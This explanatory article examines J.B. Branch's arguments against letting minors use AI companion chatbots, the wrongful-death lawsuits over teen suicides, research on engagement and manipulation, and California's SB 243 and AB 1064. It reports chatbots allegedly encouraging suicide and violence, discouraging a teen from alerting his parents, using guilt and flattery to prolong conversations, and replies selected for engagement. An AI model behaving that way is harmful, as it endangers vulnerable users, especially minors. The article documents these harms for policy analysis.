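# J.B. Branch on AI companion chatbots and child safety laws

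## Who J.B. Branch is and the teen deaths behind the debate

J.B. Branch is AI Governance and Technology Policy Counsel in the Congress Watch division of Public Citizen, a US consumer advocacy group, and argues that minors should not have access to AI companion chatbots. According to the Federation of American Scientists' page *J.B. Branch*, Branch has a law degree from Georgetown and a master's in public administration from the Harvard Kennedy School, and held a legal fellowship at the Center for AI and Digital Policy before joining Public Citizen. Branch's two main texts on companion chatbots are the essay *AI Companions Are Not Your Teen's Friend* (Fall 2025) and the podcast interview *Making AI Chatbots Safer* (November 2025). Both appeared in Issues in Science and Technology, a quarterly that the National Academy of Sciences publishes with Arizona State University.

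### What a companion chatbot is

A companion chatbot simulates an ongoing personal relationship with a friend, partner or confidant. It runs on a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text to produce plausible replies, so nobody writes them in advance. The cases below involve the companion apps Character.AI, Replika and Chai.

Branch's essay compares companion chatbots with older digital companions. The Tamagotchi of the 1990s and the Horse Prince app of the 2010s also pestered their owners for attention, but they had a limited script, and Branch thinks this kept any attachment low-stakes for most users and easy to end. A modern companion can draw on personal details that the user typed months earlier, so a conversation can pick up where an old one stopped. Developers also give it a personality, with quirks and apparent feelings. It may say that a reply was slow because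 it was away, or apologize for nagging and say it missed the user. This can keep users talking if they believe the feelings are real, even if the software feels nothing.

OpenAI offers ChatGPT as a general assistant for tasks like homework or drafting emails, but it can come to play the same role because it has the same two features. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that represents several families suing OpenAI, argues on its case page for *Lacey v. OpenAI* that the company designed one model, GPT-4o, to track past conversations, mirror users' emotions and respond with affection and flattery. This is the plaintiffs' side of the case, but users' behavior fits the description. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, people who had grown attached to it objected strongly, and the company later restored it for paying customers. In the Public Citizen report *Counterfeit Companionship*, Claypool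 (2026) calls general products of this sort "companion-like."

In a 2025 survey of more than a thousand Americans aged 13 to 17 by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children's media, 72% had used an AI companion at least once. In the interview, Branch attributed the appeal to ordinary adolescent problems, such as a crush who isn't interested or a lack of friends. According to the essay, at least 31% of teenagers find a companion more enjoyable to talk to than their friends, but this looks like a misreading. Claypool reports that in the same survey, 21% found the conversations as satisfying as those with real friends and 10% found them more satisfying.

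### The cases

Branch's essay cites five cases and names none of the people in them. Two are teenagers who died, one is a child in Texas who did not, and two are grown men. (In the United States, anyone who needs help can call or text 988, the suicide and crisis lifeline.)

Sewell Setzer III, of Florida, was 14 when he died by suicide on 28 February 2024. He had used Character.AI for about ten months and had become attached to a character modeled on one from *Game of Thrones*. Court documents include an exchange from the moments before his death in which the chatbot encouraged him to "come home" to it. His mother, Megan Garcia, filed a lawsuit in October 2024. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports her claims that the relationship caused her son to withdraw from his family, that the company had failed to build proper safeguards, and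 that the platform did not respond adequately when he began to express thoughts of self-harm. Public Citizen's statement on the death, *Addictive and Abusive Human-Like Chatbots Pose Deadly Threat to Users*, came from Rick Claypool, a research director there, rather than Branch. Claypool called the death "a devastating example" of the danger in making software seem human.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT about schoolwork, his private life and eventually his plans to kill himself. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. The suit claims wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The parents allege that ChatGPT discouraged their son from alerting them and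 gave him information that helped him die. They also allege, according to Fortune (2025), that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but let them continue because the company put engagement ahead of safety.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company, in its answer to the suit, wrote that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told it about recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he first used it. Neither side disputes that the conversations took place. The two accounts are partly compatible, since a chatbot can refer a user to a helpline a hundred times and still, in other messages, do what the parents describe.

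No one died in the Texas case. Branch's essay reports an accusation that a Character.AI chatbot encouraged a child to kill his parents after they limited his screen time. In September 2025, a mother from what seems to be the same family testified anonymously to the Senate Judiciary Committee about her autistic teenage son. Public Citizen's web edition of *Counterfeit Companionship* relays her allegation that the chatbot implied killing one's parents would be an "understandable" response to such limits, which is milder than encouraging it. She also alleged that her son received sexualized messages and encouragement to hurt himself, and that he needed psychiatric hospitalization.

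There is less evidence about the chatbot's role in the two men's deaths. A Belgian husband and father, called "Pierre" in the reports, died by suicide after several weeks of talking to a chatbot on the Chai app, partly about his fears over climate change. Press accounts from 2023 describe messages of love and jealousy, and Branch writes that the bot urged him to join it "in paradise". Claypool wrote in January 2026 that the Belgian authorities were investigating. The man's death is established, but the evidence for the chatbot's part in it comes from the press accounts.

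A criminal court in the United Kingdom sentenced a 21-year-old man to nine years in prison for breaking into Windsor Castle intending to kill the queen. Branch writes that a Replika chatbot had encouraged him. The sentence settles what the man did and intended, but not how much the chatbot contributed.

Juliana Peralta, of Colorado, was younger than either of the boys who died, but Branch's essay does not mention her. She died by suicide on 8 November 2023, aged 13, after using Character.AI for three months. She had told one of its characters that she felt isolated from her friends and was considering suicide. According to Claypool, who quotes the chat log, the character told her that she "can't think of solutions like that" and that they would work through it together. That reply appears to discourage suicide, but her parents allege that the product made her believe it was "better than human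 friends" and so cut her off from people who could have stepped in. If they are right, a filter that only blocked dangerous content would have missed the problem.

### Where the lawsuits stand

The families who sued Character.AI have mostly stopped litigating. A filing of 7 January 2026 in Garcia's case shows a settlement with the company, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which now employs both men. Duffy reports that the defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. These presumably include the Peralta suit and the Texas family's. MLex's *Google, Character.AI settle wrongful death lawsuits filed by parents* (2026) describes an agreement "in principle", with motions to pause the suits. The terms were not available when the news broke. By then Character.AI had already barred under-18s from back-and-forth conversations with its chatbots.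 A settlement means that no jury will decide whether the allegations are true.

In 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss several of Garcia's claims. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's facts are true and decides only whether the law could offer a remedy, so the court made no finding about why Setzer died. The ruling is important for two legal points, which National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) sets out. The court treated the chatbot as a product, at least for claims aimed at specific design features. That helps plaintiffs because a maker can be strictly liable for a defective product even if nobody proves it was careless. The court also accepted that Character.AI could assert its users' First Amendment rights, but was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output is protected speech.

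In February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court coordinated the Raine suit with eleven other cases against OpenAI (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). The plaintiffs' motion discussed eight cases. Five were wrongful death claims, and two of those concerned minors: Raine and Amaurie Lacey, a 17-year-old from Georgia (The Volokh Conspiracy, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026).

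By 1 December 2026, 33 coordinated suits were before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The parties still dispute whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI calls it a service, which would take it outside strict product liability, while the families call ChatGPT's emotional design a defect. The Florida ruling tends to support the families' position but does not bind a California judge.

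One of the newer plaintiffs is Charbel Habib, whose son Mathias, 15, died by suicide in Lebanon in April 2026. Habib told KQED, in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, that conversations with ChatGPT made Mathias believe a character like his was bound to suffer. The suit alleges that the chatbot romanticized death and did not end the conversation when Mathias expressed suicidal thoughts.

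States have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June, and the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each filed suit on 14 October 2026. The main charge is deception, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims to parents and others that its product was safe, when it was harmful. Deception may be easier to prove than wrongful death, since a state should not have to show that ChatGPT caused any one person's suicide.

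### Public Citizen's count of eleven deaths

*Counterfeit Companionship*, which Public Citizen published on 27 January 2026, lists eleven suicides "attributed to AI companions and companion-like products". Claypool wrote it, and in the acknowledgments thanks Branch and three other colleagues, Ilana Beller, Paul Alan Levy and Robert Weissman, for feedback and editorial contributions.

Four of the eleven were under 18: Peralta, Setzer, Raine and Lacey. The other seven were adults, including a 56-year-old man who also killed his mother. Eight of the eleven had been using ChatGPT, two Character.AI and one Chai, so most of the deaths on this list about companionship involve a general assistant.

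Claypool compiled the list from lawsuits and news stories. Eight entries link to a family's complaint, and the other three rely on press reports. Claypool does not explain alongside the list how the cases were found or what qualified a death for inclusion, except that the drug-related death of a 19-year-old student is set apart because it was not a suicide. The wording is sometimes firmer than the evidence supports. For instance, the entry on Lacey states much of the complaint's account as fact, including that the chatbot first suggested a professional or a helpline and then went back to offering itself as the support he needed.

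A complaint can't prove cause by itself. Lawyers write it to win, choose which messages to quote, and file it before the other side has answered. Suicide also rarely has a single cause. OpenAI says Raine had years of earlier risk factors, and one of the adults on the list had diagnoses of bipolar disorder and schizophrenia. Claypool cites an estimate by Altman that about 1,500 suicidal people may be talking to ChatGPT in a given week. With that many, some users would die by suicide even if the chatbot had no effect, and a list of deaths has no comparison group to show whether the rate is higher than it would be without the chatbot. A list of deaths also leaves out anyone the software helped. In a survey of 1,000 student users of Replika, which Claypool also cites, 3% credited the app with halting their suicidal thoughts.

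The transcripts are still troubling. If they are accurate and complete, they show what a company's software wrote to a person in danger, and people can judge that output unacceptable without knowing whether a different reply would have saved a life. The count of deaths may also be too low, because a death is included only if somebody finds the conversations and takes them to a lawyer or a reporter. Lacey had deleted his earlier conversations before the day he died.

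## Branch's case against companion chatbots and company safeguards

The lawsuits can't show how often companion chatbots harm teenagers. Branch's essay in Issues in Science and Technology gives a general account of how the harm comes about, which would apply to many teenagers whose families never sue. Developers make chatbots seem human, so users grow attached and talk for longer, which earns the company more money. Branch considers adolescents the least able to resist and would keep them off these products entirely. There is fairly good evidence that warm, human-like replies appeal to teenagers, but much less that teenagers become attached more easily than adults.

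### Human-like design and attachment

In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) tested how human-like chatbot replies appealed to 284 American adolescents aged 11 to 15 and a parent of each. Everyone read two short chats about a student whose classmates had ignored their ideas for a group project. In one, the chatbot replied personally and affectionately and promised always to be there to listen. In the other, it gave similar advice but pointed out that AI has no feelings. Among the adolescents, excluding the 31 who were unsure or wanted neither chatbot, 67% preferred the affectionate one and 14% the plainer one. They also rated the affectionate one as emotionally closer (3.6 against 2.8 out of 5), but not as significantly more helpful. Most parents who made a choice also preferred the affectionate version, though by a smaller margin.

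Nobody in this study talked to a chatbot, and a feeling of closeness after reading 175 words is much weaker than attachment. There are many first-hand accounts of attachment. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), an analysis of Reddit discussions relevant to teenagers, found people describing emotional dependence and chatbots replacing human company, though people who post about a problem are not a random sample of users.

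Branch relies on Common Sense Media's 2025 survey to show how common these relationships are. Robb and Mann (2025) describe the survey of 1,060 teenagers, a nationally representative sample, in full in *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*. Branch reports the 72% figure correctly, and over half of the teenagers were regular users. However, the survey defined companions broadly and included ChatGPT when a teenager used it as one. Robb told Education Week (2025) that some respondents might have confused companions with ordinary chatbots, which would inflate the 72%.

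The full results confirm that Branch misread the 31% figure. Most of that group found companions only about as satisfying to talk to as their friends, while 67% of respondents found them less satisfying. These numbers are still hard to interpret because they include answers from teenagers who had never used a companion.

Other results in the survey are less alarming than Branch's essay suggests. Among teenagers who had used companions, 80% spent more time with their friends than with the software, and only 6% spent less. Branch notes that 7% gave practicing social skills as a reason for using companions, but omits that 39% had applied skills practiced this way in real life. A third of users, or about a quarter of all teenagers, had taken something important or serious to a companion instead of a person, and this result helps Branch's case most.

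### Attachment, time and money

Branch's essay also objects to the "controlling language" that companions use to keep people talking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) measured how often this happens when a user tries to leave. They had GPT-4o play the user in 200 conversations on each of six apps. After four exchanges, it sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now", and two people classified the app's reply. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used some form of emotional manipulation, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai.

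The sixth app, Flourish, is a wellness product from a public benefit corporation, and it produced no manipulative replies. So a company can evidently build a companion that doesn't manipulate users when they say goodbye. It is less clear whether the other companies planned their apps' manipulative replies. Users write many of Character.AI's characters, and a model trained on human dialogue might produce such lines because people in stories say similar things.

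The same researchers then ran an experiment with 1,161 American adults, whose average age was 42. Participants chatted with a purpose-built companion for 15 minutes and said goodbye. Those who got a polite farewell stayed another 16 seconds and sent 0.2 messages on average. Those who were told that the chatbot wanted to say one more thing before they went stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other four manipulative replies also lengthened the conversation, but by less.

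This is good evidence that a company can design a chatbot to keep people using it longer, though here only by a minute or so. It's weaker evidence for Branch's claim that attachment keeps them there, because curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment or guilt, explained why people stayed. In another experiment, the tactics also made people more inclined to give up the app, which would cost the company money.

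Fang, Liu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a longer study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025). They asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. As Branch would expect, the engaging voice kept people talking longest, at 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. But after the researchers adjusted for time spent, people who used that voice ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than those who used text.

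The trial's best-known finding is that heavier users ended up lonelier and more dependent, and spent less time with other people. This is only a correlation, since the researchers did not decide who would be a heavy user. People whose lives were getting worse for other reasons may have talked to ChatGPT more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and the researchers could not rule out that the holidays or the season caused this.

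Some direct evidence weighs against treating companion chatbots as unusually addictive. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day randomized trial in which 183 people either chatted with a companion every day or played word games. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

Branch's essay names advertising, affiliate marketing and paid subscriptions as sources of revenue. This fits most of the apps that De Freitas and colleagues audited. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai carried ads, and every app but Flourish sold premium extras. In the interview, Branch added that the conversations are valuable too, because companies are running out of fresh text to train their models on. But each reply costs money to generate, so a company may well lose money on a teenager who chats for hours on a free plan without ads.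 The incentive Branch describes therefore depends on how each product makes money.

### Whether adolescents are less able to resist

Branch's case for treating adolescents differently rests on law and neuroscience. In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), the Supreme Court barred the death penalty for crimes committed before age 18. Branch quotes the court on adolescents' "lack of maturity and underdeveloped sense of responsibility". The justices also wrote that juveniles are more susceptible to outside pressure, which supports Branch's argument more directly. Still, the case was about how much blame a young offender deserves, not how a 15-year-old responds to a chatbot.

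The neuroscience has a similar gap, because brain development alone doesn't justify setting the cutoff at 18. The prefrontal cortex, which is important for making decisions and regulating emotion, continues to mature into the mid-twenties. Branch uses this to argue that the current age limit of 13 in federal children's privacy law was an arbitrary compromise. Any cutoff will be somewhat arbitrary, but the same reasoning would extend a ban to 22-year-olds, which Branch does not propose.

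The experiments by De Freitas and colleagues and the MIT trial had adult participants, so they can't fill this gap. Researchers would need to compare adolescents with adults to show that adolescents are more susceptible. Most adults have also already learned how to make friends and get through an argument, so their results after four weeks of chatting can't show how several years of it would affect someone who is still learning those skills. The effect could be larger or smaller than in adults.

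Kim and colleagues did find that adolescents who preferred the affectionate chatbot had weaker family relationships and more anxiety than those who preferred the plainer one. The researchers describe the first group as socially and emotionally vulnerable, but this seems too strong. Their anxiety score was 51.3 on a scale where the average young person scores 50, so they were about as anxious as is typical for their age. The adolescents who preferred the plainer chatbot were less anxious than average, at 44.9.

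The Jed Foundation (2026), a suicide prevention nonprofit, surveyed more than 5,500 middle and high school students in 21 schools and districts that take part in its programs. More than one in ten talked to AI for companionship. Students who did so, or who used AI for emotional support, tended to be lonelier and have poorer mental health, and were more likely to have a history of suicidal thoughts and behavior.

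That history may have begun before they used a chatbot. Kayla Anderson, who led the research, told NPR (*Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots*, 2026) that the data can't show whether AI contributes to distress or distressed students turn to AI. Anne Maheux, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina who was not involved, said preliminary data from other researchers suggest that both happen. If so, Branch would be partly right, but nobody yet knows how large the effect is.

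Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) found a similar pattern in a survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17. Of those who used AI daily, 54% felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. The survey's definition of AI included search summaries and homework tools, so the finding is even weaker evidence about companions.

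### Why safeguards fail in long conversations

Branch thinks safeguards fail because they conflict with the product's purpose. In the interview, Branch gives the example of a user who keeps pressing a chatbot about suicide. Branch says the model eventually "realizes" that the user enjoys the subject and produces more of it to maximize engagement.

OpenAI admitted in a post of 26 August 2025, *Helping People When They Need It Most*, that its safeguards are more reliable in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first, but many messages later give an answer that goes against its safeguards. OpenAI did not attribute this to engagement, and wrote in the same post that it does not aim to hold people's attention.

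Branch's explanation is probably wrong for a general assistant like ChatGPT, at least if taken literally. A company first trains a language model to predict text, then adjusts it to produce more of the kinds of replies that people judge to be better. People often prefer replies that agree with them or flatter them, so the model comes to do both, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. This training rewards replies that people approve of, and it doesn't have to measure how long anyone keeps talking.

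The model generates each reply from its existing training and the text so far, and it normally doesn't learn during a conversation. Hundreds of messages about suicide in that text can make another reply like them more likely. Safety training may also have less influence by then if it mostly used short conversations. A sycophantic model would make this worse by agreeing with whatever the user believes.

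Training a chatbot on users' approval can itself cause harm. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The company later wrote that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had likely contributed.

Some companion products do select for engagement, however. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine et al., 2023) describes a system on the Chai app that generated candidate replies and rejected those that a second model scored as less engaging. Conversations became up to 70% longer. Branch's description is close to literally true of a product like this. A company could get a similar result by testing several models on its users and keeping the one they returned to most.

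The two explanations suggest different fixes. A company that scores replies for engagement can stop doing so, but if safeguards weaken as a conversation gets longer, limiting its length would help more. Branch also suggests time limits, which make sense under either explanation.

### What the companies have changed

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November and limit them to two hours a day until then. Minors could still use its characters to make things like videos and stories. The company cited recent news reports and questions from regulators, and promised better age checks. Branch recorded the interview that same day and said Character.AI was "onto something". Branch also thought the decision disproved the industry's claim that such restrictions are impossible.

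That was premature, since the company had only announced a rule and nobody knew how many minors would get around it. Robb and Mann had complained a few months earlier that companion apps let users state their own age. Character.AI could also absorb the loss of minors, who it said made up less than 10% of its users. A similar rule would be harder to apply to ChatGPT, where a teenager may ask for help with an essay and then start talking about a breakup.

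OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. A parent who links accounts with a teenager can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off features such as memory and voice. The parent can't read the conversations, but OpenAI may send an alert if it detects signs of acute distress. A teenager can avoid the controls by using another account. Geoffrey Fowler, a *Washington Post* columnist, reported doing this in minutes. In January 2026, OpenAI began using behavior to estimate which users are under 18, which could identify some of these accounts.

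Branch's essay mentions a congressional investigation into Meta for allowing its chatbots to have sexually charged conversations with teenagers. Democratic members of Congress had asked Meta to consider a voluntary ban for under-18s, and Branch writes that the company ignored them. Public Citizen joined a coalition letter to Meta in 2025. That October, Meta said parents would be able to block their teenagers' private chats with its AI characters. In January 2026, it announced it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters until a new version was ready, though teenagers could still use its general assistant.

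Little evidence yet shows whether these safeguards protect teenagers. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an updated GPT-5 model behaved as intended in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. The company's own test measured the model's replies, not what happened to users.

Surveys from 2026 suggest that measures that rely on parents or stated ages will miss many children. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 63% of the young people who asked chatbots for mental health advice had told nobody about it. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 17% of children who used chatbots had seen something they considered inappropriate, and only a third of those had told a trusted adult. The same survey found that 58% of children aged 9 to 12 had used a chatbot, although most popular chatbots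 set a minimum age of 13. Neither survey compared children with and without the new controls.

Branch also criticizes crisis referrals. Character.AI added a feature that directs users to a suicide hotline when they type certain phrases. Branch argues that this leaves users to seek help themselves, which a suicidal teenager may be too anxious, ashamed or hopeless to do. Branch would have a trained person join the conversation if the danger continues, and would notify the parents. RAND's finding supports the worry that many teenagers won't reach out to anyone, but it also suggests a risk in Branch's solution. Some teenagers may confide in a chatbot because nobody else will find out, and alerts could lead them to stop talking about their problems at all.

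A teenager who believes they are already talking to a therapist also has less reason to call a hotline when a chatbot refers them to one. In June 2025, Public Citizen joined a complaint, led by the Consumer Federation of America, about "therapist" characters on Character.AI and Meta's platform. The groups alleged that these chatbots falsely claimed to be licensed and to keep conversations confidential.

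### Checking Branch's figure for suicidal users

In the interview, Branch said from memory that either 0.007% or 0.07% of Character.AI's users have conversations involving suicidal thoughts, and that this is a huge number when multiplied by 20 million users. Those rates equal 1,400 and 14,000 people, respectively.

The figure almost certainly comes from OpenAI, which published a set of estimates about ChatGPT two days before Branch spoke. One of them was 0.07%, but it referred to users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. For conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, the figure was 0.15%. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this comes to 1.2 million people a week, or more than 80 times Branch's higher number. (Altman's estimate of 1,500 was much lower because it was a rough guess at how many users go on to die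 by suicide.)

Branch named the wrong company and the wrong condition, and gave a number that was far too small. The 1.2 million includes adults, and it does not mean that ChatGPT made any of them suicidal. OpenAI also warned that conversations this rare are difficult to detect and count, so the true number could be quite different. Branch wants companies to give such data to a regulator that audits them regularly, which would at least let someone outside OpenAI check the estimate.

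## California's 2025 chatbot bills and the state laws that followed

California has enacted a limited version of the reporting requirement that Branch wants. On 13 October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, which will require companies to tell the state each year how often their companion chatbots referred users to crisis services. The same day, he vetoed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot unless it passed a safety test. Branch favors an outright ban, which neither bill imposed, though AB 1064 might have come close in practice.

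### What SB 243 requires

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), by State Senator Steve Padilla, defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like replies and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", for instance by sustaining a relationship across several conversations. It exempts customer service bots, productivity tools, video game characters that discuss only the game, and simple voice assistants. Because the definition depends on what a system can do, it probably includes general assistants like ChatGPT.

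Some duties protect users of every age. Whoever offers the chatbot, called the operator, must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. The operator must also maintain and publish a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content involving suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a hotline or text line. Operators must also warn users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

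Three more duties apply only if the operator knows a user is a minor. It must tell the minor that they are talking to AI. At least every three hours in a continuing conversation, it must remind them to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. It must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. Sexual role-play in text seems to be allowed if the chatbot doesn't directly tell the minor to do this.

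These protections are weak. SB 243 doesn't require companies to find out users' ages, so a company may not have to give any extra protection to a 13-year-old who enters a false birth date. Three hours is also a long time between reminders. Before Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors, it temporarily limited them to two hours a day, so a minor who kept to that limit would not have seen a reminder.

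Under SB 243, operators must report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention from 1 July 2027. They must give the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year and describe their protocols, and the office will publish the data. The reports will not show what happened to users afterwards. A rise in referrals could mean that more users were in distress or that the company had become better at noticing distress. Branch also wants audits, which SB 243 does not require.

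Anyone injured by a violation has a private right of action, so they can sue without waiting for a government agency. They can recover legal fees and either their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

### AB 1064's safety test

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote AB 1064, and Common Sense Media sponsored it. The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *CA AB 1064 September 2025 (Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act)* (2025), has a narrower definition than SB 243. A companion chatbot had to do three things: remember earlier conversations to personalize later ones, ask emotional questions that the user hadn't prompted, and sustain a dialogue about personal matters. A company could offer such a chatbot to a minor only if it was "not foreseeably capable" of any of the following:

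1. encouraging self-harm, suicidal thoughts, violence, drug or alcohol use, or disordered eating
2. offering therapy without a licensed professional's direct supervision, or discouraging the minor from seeking help
3. encouraging the minor to harm others or break the law
4. having sexually explicit interactions with the minor
5. putting validation of the user's beliefs or wishes ahead of factual accuracy or the minor's safety
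6. optimizing engagement at the expense of the first five requirements

This test covers what the chatbot could do, whether or not it ever did it. That is very hard for a language model to meet, because a developer can make bad replies rare but can't rule them out. A court might have interpreted "foreseeably" leniently and excused freak failures. But a company whose own tests turn up occasional bad replies would struggle to argue that the next one was unforeseeable, and OpenAI had published such results for GPT-5.

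Until 2027, the restriction would have applied only if the company actually knew the user was a minor. After that, the company would have had to treat a user as a minor unless it had reasonably determined otherwise. The attorney general could have sought $25,000 per violation. Minors who suffered actual harm, or their parents, could have sued for damages, including punitive damages.

Suppose a 15-year-old girl tells a role-play character that she has thought about harming herself. Under SB 243, the app has to refer her to a crisis service, whatever her age. If the company knows she is 15, it must also tell her that the character is AI and remind her to take breaks. The conversation can continue, and SB 243 doesn't require anyone to tell her parents. If the character later encourages her to hurt herself, she could sue, but the company might argue that it had a protocol and that one bad reply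 didn't violate the law. The law's text doesn't make clear whether that defense would succeed.

Under AB 1064, offering a teenager a chatbot character would have been illegal if the character met the bill's definition and the company could foresee it encouraging self-harm. The company could have broken the law before she typed anything, even if the character then responded sensibly. However, AB 1064 did not require crisis referrals, and it would not have protected a teenager who got past a reasonable age check. SB 243 would still have required a referral in that case. The two bills would have worked well together, and Newsom could have signed both.

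### The lobbying and the veto

SB 243 was stronger earlier in 2025. In July, it still required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from offering unpredictable rewards or encouraging more engagement, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)*. Early versions also required outside audits. Legislators removed the audits after companies raised concerns about cost and confidentiality, according to a letter from the technology trade group TechNet quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). Losing the engagement rule mattered most for Branch's argument, which centers on engagement.

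Common Sense Media and another child safety group, Mothers Against Media Addiction, withdrew their support for the weakened bill and backed AB 1064 instead, as Tech Policy Press' *What Tech Bills California Governor Newsom Signed or Vetoed in 2025* reports. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and the California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics also supported AB 1064, according to Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbot Bill on Gov. Newsom's Desk Receives New Wave of Support*. AB 1064 passed the Assembly 60 to 8 and the Senate 31 to 6.

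Technology groups asked Newsom to veto both bills but objected more strongly to AB 1064. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which led a coalition against it, called SB 243 "more targeted" in CCIA's *California Wraps Up Legislative Session With AI, Chatbot Measures Under Consideration* (2025). According to the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025), the coalition argued that AB 1064's definition included general-purpose AI and that no such system could pass the bill's test, so companies would shut out everyone under 18. The coalition said students would then lose customized tutors and translation tools.

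The coalition was probably right about the test but overstated the consequences. A company could have avoided the test by removing any one of the three features in the definition. A chatbot with memory turned off for minors, for example, could still have explained algebra to them. This would have been harder for a company like Character.AI, whose product depends on continuing relationships.

The coalition also objected to the rule about validation and accuracy. It asked what a chatbot should tell a seven-year-old who wants to know if Santa is real, or a child who asks whether a sick parent will die. These examples raise a real problem, because a kind answer to a frightened child may well put comfort ahead of accuracy. Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) reports that some critics went further and said the bill would have required factually accurate answers. The text did not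 require this, since a chatbot can make a mistake without trying to please the user.

In his veto message, Newsom wrote that AB 1064's restrictions were so broad that they "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products. He argued that adolescents need to learn to use AI safely and judge its output critically, which they can't do if the state keeps it from them. This is a good reason to let teenagers use a general assistant for research, but a much weaker one to let them have a simulated girlfriend. Newsom called the interactions the bill addressed "abhorrent" and promised to work on another bill the following year, building on SB 243.

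Bauer-Kahan said she was "sorely disappointed to see Governor Newsom side with Big Tech", according to Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*. In *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025), Common Sense Media, the sponsor of AB 1064, described the bill as a set of basic safety requirements rather than a ban and blamed a "multimillion-dollar pressure campaign" for the veto.

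The available lobbying figures are smaller than that. In the first half of 2025, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress each reported spending nearly $200,000 on lobbying in California, CCIA $60,000 and the American Innovators Network $40,000, according to Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*. The total is less than $500,000 and includes lobbying on many other bills. However, it excludes individual companies' own spending and the months just before the veto, when lobbying was probably heaviest.

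### Branch's position and Public Citizen's model law

Branch recorded the podcast interview 16 days after the veto. When asked about state laws, Branch mentioned one in Utah and a bill on teenagers' use of AI companions that Newsom had recently signed, which must be SB 243. Branch called such measures "a start" and said many of them limit minors' access or time, though SB 243 does neither. Branch didn't mention AB 1064 in the interview and doesn't seem to have commented publicly on it or the veto anywhere else.

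Public Citizen's position on the two bills is also unclear. The Senate Judiciary Committee did not list it among the supporters or opponents of AB 1064 in July 2025. Its state tracker, *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, includes both bills but endorses neither. The tracker classifies SB 243 as protecting minors from "extreme harms" and AB 1064 as protecting them from "manipulative features".

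In the interview, Branch asked for a "bright line" that blocks teenagers from companions altogether. SB 243 lets the 15-year-old in the example keep talking to her character, and AB 1064 would have let a company offer her a companion if it was safe enough. If the CCIA coalition was right that companies would respond to AB 1064 by shutting out minors, the bill would have had much the same effect as Branch's ban, and would have affected general assistants too.

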